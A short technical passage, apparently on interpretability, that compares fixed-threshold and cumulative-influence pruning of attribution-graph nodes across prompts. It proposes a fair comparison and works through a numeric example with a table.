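A fair test would need many prompts, because on a single graph either rule can usually be set to keep the same nodes as the other. Researchers could score the nodes for every prompt once, set the two thresholds so that both rules keep the same total number of nodes, and then compare the graphs. The graphs would differ only in how each rule divides the nodes among the prompts.

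The result would also depend on the averaging method. Suppose the effects on one prompt are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and those on another are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each rule may keep four nodes in total, and the effects are additive.

| | Fixed cut at 0.5 | Cumulative cut at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes kept on the first prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Nodes kept on the second prompt | 0 | 2 |
| Share of the total effect on both prompts | 91% | 70% |
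| Average share per prompt | 50% | 70% |

The fixed threshold is better for explaining as much of the total effect as possible, because every node it keeps has a larger effect than any node it drops. If each prompt counts equally, cumulative-influence pruning is better. In a real model the effects would not simply add up, so only an experiment could show how large either advantage is.
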